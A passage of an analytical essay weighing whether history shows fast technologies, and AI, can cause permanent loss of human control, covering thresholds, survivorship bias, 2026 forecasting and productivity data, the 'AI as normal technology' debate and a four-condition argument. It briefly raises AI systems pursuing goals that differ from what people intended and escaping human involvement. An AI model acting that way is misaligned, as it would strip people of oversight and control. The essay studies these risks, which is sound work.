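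The formula also assumes that the episodes were independent. They may all have ended safely for the same reason, such as employers' and governments' need for people's labour. Suppose there is an even chance that one shared safeguard would have prevented a permanent loss in all fifty cases, and that the risk per episode without it was either 5% or 0.1%. The fifty safe episodes then favour the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1, about as much as twelve independent episodes would. If AI removed that safeguard, the record would be much weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests.

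Critics of the argument about AI can compile a long historical record only by including slow or trivial technologies, while defenders who count only close analogues of AI have almost no cases. Each side has an incentive to choose the comparison class that suits it. A fair count would include technologies whose harms could have spread by themselves or become irreversible, whether or not they did. That leaves perhaps a dozen cases, which is enough to count against high estimates of risk but not against moderate ones.

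### A threshold that nobody can locate

A defender of the argument about AI may reply that all earlier change stayed below a threshold. This is reasonable, since control over a fast process can fail suddenly when errors begin to grow faster than people can correct them. A person who has balanced broom handles a hundred times may still drop a pencil at once, because a pencil tips over faster. Success below the threshold is therefore poor evidence about what happens above it.

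Without a number for the threshold, no evidence can refute the argument. Von Neumann expected the crisis over technology to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. A supporter could have said in 1985, and again after the internet spread, that the threshold was a little further off. If no possible history would count against the argument, the historical record can't support it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, found the same gap in another argument about AI. Some people expect economic and technical pressures to turn AI systems into single-minded pursuers of goals. Grace replied that these pressures are finite, and that nobody had measured how strong they are or how single-minded a system would have to be to cause disaster. The speed argument also depends on two unknowns, the pace of change and the pace at which people would lose control.

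The defender can repair the reply by stating the threshold in advance. Suppose a certain harm can double ten times between the first visible sign and the point at which no one can undo it. If people take five years to respond, they lose control when the harm doubles more often than once every six months. CFC production had been doubling about every seven years, and governments took 13 years to agree on limits, so at its old pace production would have doubled only about twice in that time. By this standard CFCs were well below the threshold, so they don't test what happens above it. The defender would then need to give a similar estimate for AI, including what exactly is doubling.

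### People as the slowest step

A better reason to think AI might cross a threshold that other technologies did not is that it could remove people from the development process. People have so far been a necessary step in developing every technology, and usually one of the slowest. Someone had to design each steam engine, raise the money for it, install it and learn to run it. If engineers need a month to design and approve each new version of a machine, there can be at most twelve versions a year, and other people have some chance of following the changes. AI that did the research, design and approval would remove this limit. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a similar point about labour, noting that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and that it is unclear what they would turn to once machines did brain work as well.

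This reply is stronger than merely asserting a threshold because people can check whether it is coming true. They can measure how much AI research work still needs a person and how long each remaining human step takes.

The argument about AI still doesn't show that people would lose control. A slow human step limits the pace of change without giving anyone a say over its direction, and the children who worked in the cotton mills had no such say. People can also keep control of a process they no longer take part in by setting limits beforehand, as they did on the stock exchange. Other steps are slow too, since trials take time, concrete has to set, and a new chip factory takes years to build whoever designs it.

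If the defender replies that AI differs from every earlier technology in the respect that matters most, they cannot also cite those technologies as evidence of danger. Their case has to rest on what AI systems do and how people use them.

### Near misses and missing witnesses

Counting only disasters can make a dangerous record look safe, because a series of risky nuclear alarms can easily end without a war. The evidence should therefore include near misses, which make the nuclear record look considerably worse than the absence of nuclear war suggests.

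But a near miss is also a case in which a safeguard worked. When officers dismissed an alarm after six minutes, the warning system had failed and a second check caught the failure. We can't work out the risk from the number of alarms without estimating how likely that check was to fail. The false alarms are also a reason to fear missiles on high alert but provide very little evidence about railways or vaccines, so they support a narrower worry than the one in the speed argument.

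A more radical reply is that the record had to be clean because only survivors can examine it. On this view, all the odds in the table above should be 1 to 1.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, and no experiment can settle the matter. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. It seems much more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they missed on purpose than to say that there is nothing to explain, since otherwise he would not be there to wonder about it. Similarly, a species that survives fifty dangerous episodes may have some reason to think that they were less dangerous than it feared. Those who reject the comparison say that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas most people alive today would never have been born if an earlier catastrophe had happened.

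Survivorship bias matters less here than it first appears, however philosophers resolve it. People who had permanently lost their influence over the future might still be alive and aware of it, like the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's comparison, and that has not obviously happened. The selection effect also hides only disasters that would have left no witnesses. If fast technologies often came close to destroying humanity, they should have destroyed many countries, and historians elsewhere would have recorded it. Historians have recorded conquests and famines, but few countries destroyed by a runaway technology of their own.

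Survivorship bias therefore cancels at most part of the evidence against the speed argument and adds no evidence for it. A defender who rejects the historical record because of this bias must return to whatever estimate they held before looking at history.

### Whether AI is changing things unusually fast

AI systems have improved faster than almost anyone forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world affairs, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a very hard set of mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI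 systems had solved 94% by September 2026.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Todd judges that AI solved one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

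These misses show that AI moved faster than people expected, not that it moved faster than earlier technologies. Ordinary progress can surprise experts who expect very little. Still, a forecast that proves wrong by 28 years within two years of being made is a poor sign for anyone who hopes to prepare by forecasting. One group expected more progress than occurred. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI take over AI research and become superhuman in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two members of the group, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

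Investment is also unusually fast. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that spending on American data centres and their equipment will average 3.6% of national income a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecommunications booms took. The projection depends on builders completing an enormous number of projects on schedule, so it has much the same weaknesses as the other forecasts.

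The wider economy has changed far less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised American output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported. His simulation covers only the extra demand, not any increase in workers' productivity from AI. Furman thinks he can see early signs of such an increase, but calls them "debatable and not large".

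Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Furman put American productivity growth at an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. That comes to about 14% over six and a half years, of which he credited AI with perhaps half a percentage point in total. He expects growth of around 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, and in just over seven at 10%. The economist Ilian Mihov was even more sceptical, and told Feng that he found no AI miracle in the figures.

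Similarly, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that people and firms were adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Its effects on jobs and productivity looked small, and the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a different view, that American firms are passing the low point of a "J-curve". Firms first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, according to this view, so measured productivity dips before it climbs.

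Both sets of facts can be true at once. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, and says that most forecasters, including him, had not expected any by now. The evidence supports the speed argument as it applies to new AI systems, but so far gives little support to the claim that society as a whole is changing faster than before.

Output figures offer limited reassurance because they are a slow and imprecise way to detect a loss of control. The handloom weavers lost almost three-quarters of their pay while British output per person grew by less than 1% a year. By December 2026, AI had also weakened some of the world's encryption with no visible effect on the productivity figures.

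### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI's abilities could advance quickly while society changes slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They describe four stages: people invent a method, turn it into products, decide to use those products, and then reorganise their work and institutions around them. Each stage can only move so fast, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up that last stage.

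The limits are strictest where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could put them on harder roads only after they had proved safe on easier ones. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its makers' tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and failures like this make hospitals cautious. In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons such testing is slow: developers have to wait for failures to occur in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects.

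Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI does its good and harm when people put it to use, at the end of a long chain of causes. If so, the speed argument is about the wrong stage. Everyone along the chain has chances to change the outcome, so how fast laboratories improve their systems matters much less. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because redesigning itself would not free it from laws or from the need for physical experiments and other people's cooperation.

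They also warn against confusing access with use. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Their original essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, though it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, and Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, which is still a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

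The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, even if hospitals are cautious. Doctors and lawyers began consulting chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. The paper also questions whether the limits on the pace of change are real. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect inefficient learning, which engineers could improve. This is a fair point about learning, but a city would probably still want a long safety record before it allowed a million driverless cars on its streets.

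The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same profession. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures come from different questions put to different doctors, and neither measures how often a chatbot changed what happened to a patient, which one would need to know to say who was in control.

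The most serious reply is that AI companies themselves face few of the usual barriers between an invention and its use in making the next one. They know how to use AI, face little regulation and can adopt a new system as soon as it works. If the important change happens inside a few of these companies, slow adoption by hospitals and air-traffic controllers offers little protection from it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the companies would still need the outside world to test and deploy what they had built.

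Late in 2025 the two teams published their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and cheaper, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They also expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science already looks doubtful, because AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, although people guided some of that work and mathematics, unlike much of science, needs no laboratory.

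Narayanan has kept the view and stated its limits more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. He still defended the comparison with past revolutions that October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). The following month, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, argued in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were adopting the new tools in an entirely ordinary way.

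Both camps accept that history is a good guide while people remain necessary, and a doubtful one if they do not. The disagreement has therefore narrowed to whether and when people will stop being necessary, which cannot be determined from the history of other technologies.

### The argument after narrowing

A defender who takes these objections seriously can drop the claim that speed alone is dangerous and argue more narrowly that people are likely to lose control permanently when four conditions hold at once: a harm grows by itself, it grows faster than people can correct it, nobody can undo it, and the process no longer needs any person who could stop it.

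Hardly any familiar technology meets all four.

| Technology | Harm grows by itself | Outruns correction | Cannot be undone | Needs no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, 1760–1850 | In places | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Computerised share trading | Briefly | Yes, for minutes | No | Yes, within preset limits |
| The Slammer computer worm | Yes, until it ran out of targets | Yes, for hours | No | Yes |
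| Nuclear missiles on high alert | In a crisis | Possibly | Yes | No, leaders must decide |
| Fully automatic nuclear retaliation | In a crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably | Possibly | Probably | Yes, once released |

The Slammer worm, a small program that contained no AI, spread before anyone could organise a defence. In January 2003 it began copying itself between computers, at first doubling its numbers every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet. But administrators could clear it from a machine by restarting it and keep it out with an existing patch, so the worm met every condition except irreversibility.

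Mirror bacteria and a nuclear force that fires without human approval come closest to meeting all four. An engineered virus that spread between people would come close too, but unlike mirror bacteria living in soil, it would depend on human behaviour, since people can stop meeting one another. Machines that built copies of themselves from common materials, which von Neumann studied in theory, would also qualify if anyone could make them and they escaped.

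This short list consists of things that many people already regard as possible threats to humanity, so the narrowed argument does not condemn every fast technology. However, the past can no longer refute or confirm the argument, because narrowing it excludes nearly all the relevant history. Nobody has built mirror bacteria or, as far as anyone knows, put a fully automatic nuclear force into service. Missiles on high alert are the nearest real case, and one clean episode favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 5% by only 1.05 to 1.

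Speed is also less important to the argument than before. If mirror bacteria took a century to spread through the world's soils, the result could still be irreversible, but biologists would have decades to look for something that killed them. Speed affects the outcome only when a remedy exists that people could find with more time.

Anyone applying the narrowed argument to AI has to establish each condition separately. The condition about people has the most support, since both teams in the Asterisk essay describe leading companies as planning to automate their own research. Growth that feeds on itself is plausible for the same reason, but the growth would be in the ability of AI systems, which is not in itself a harm. Someone still has to explain what error grows with that ability, such as goals that differ slightly from what people intended, or a dependence on machines that people come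 to regret. Irreversibility also needs an explanation, because people can switch off most software. Those explanations come from other arguments about AI, and speed makes the dangers they describe harder to correct in time.

The narrowed argument holds only if all four conditions are met, so people can defeat it by preventing any one of them. They could slow AI down, keep a step that only a person can complete, set an automatic limit on an outcome they can measure, or refuse to rely on a system until they have practised doing without it.
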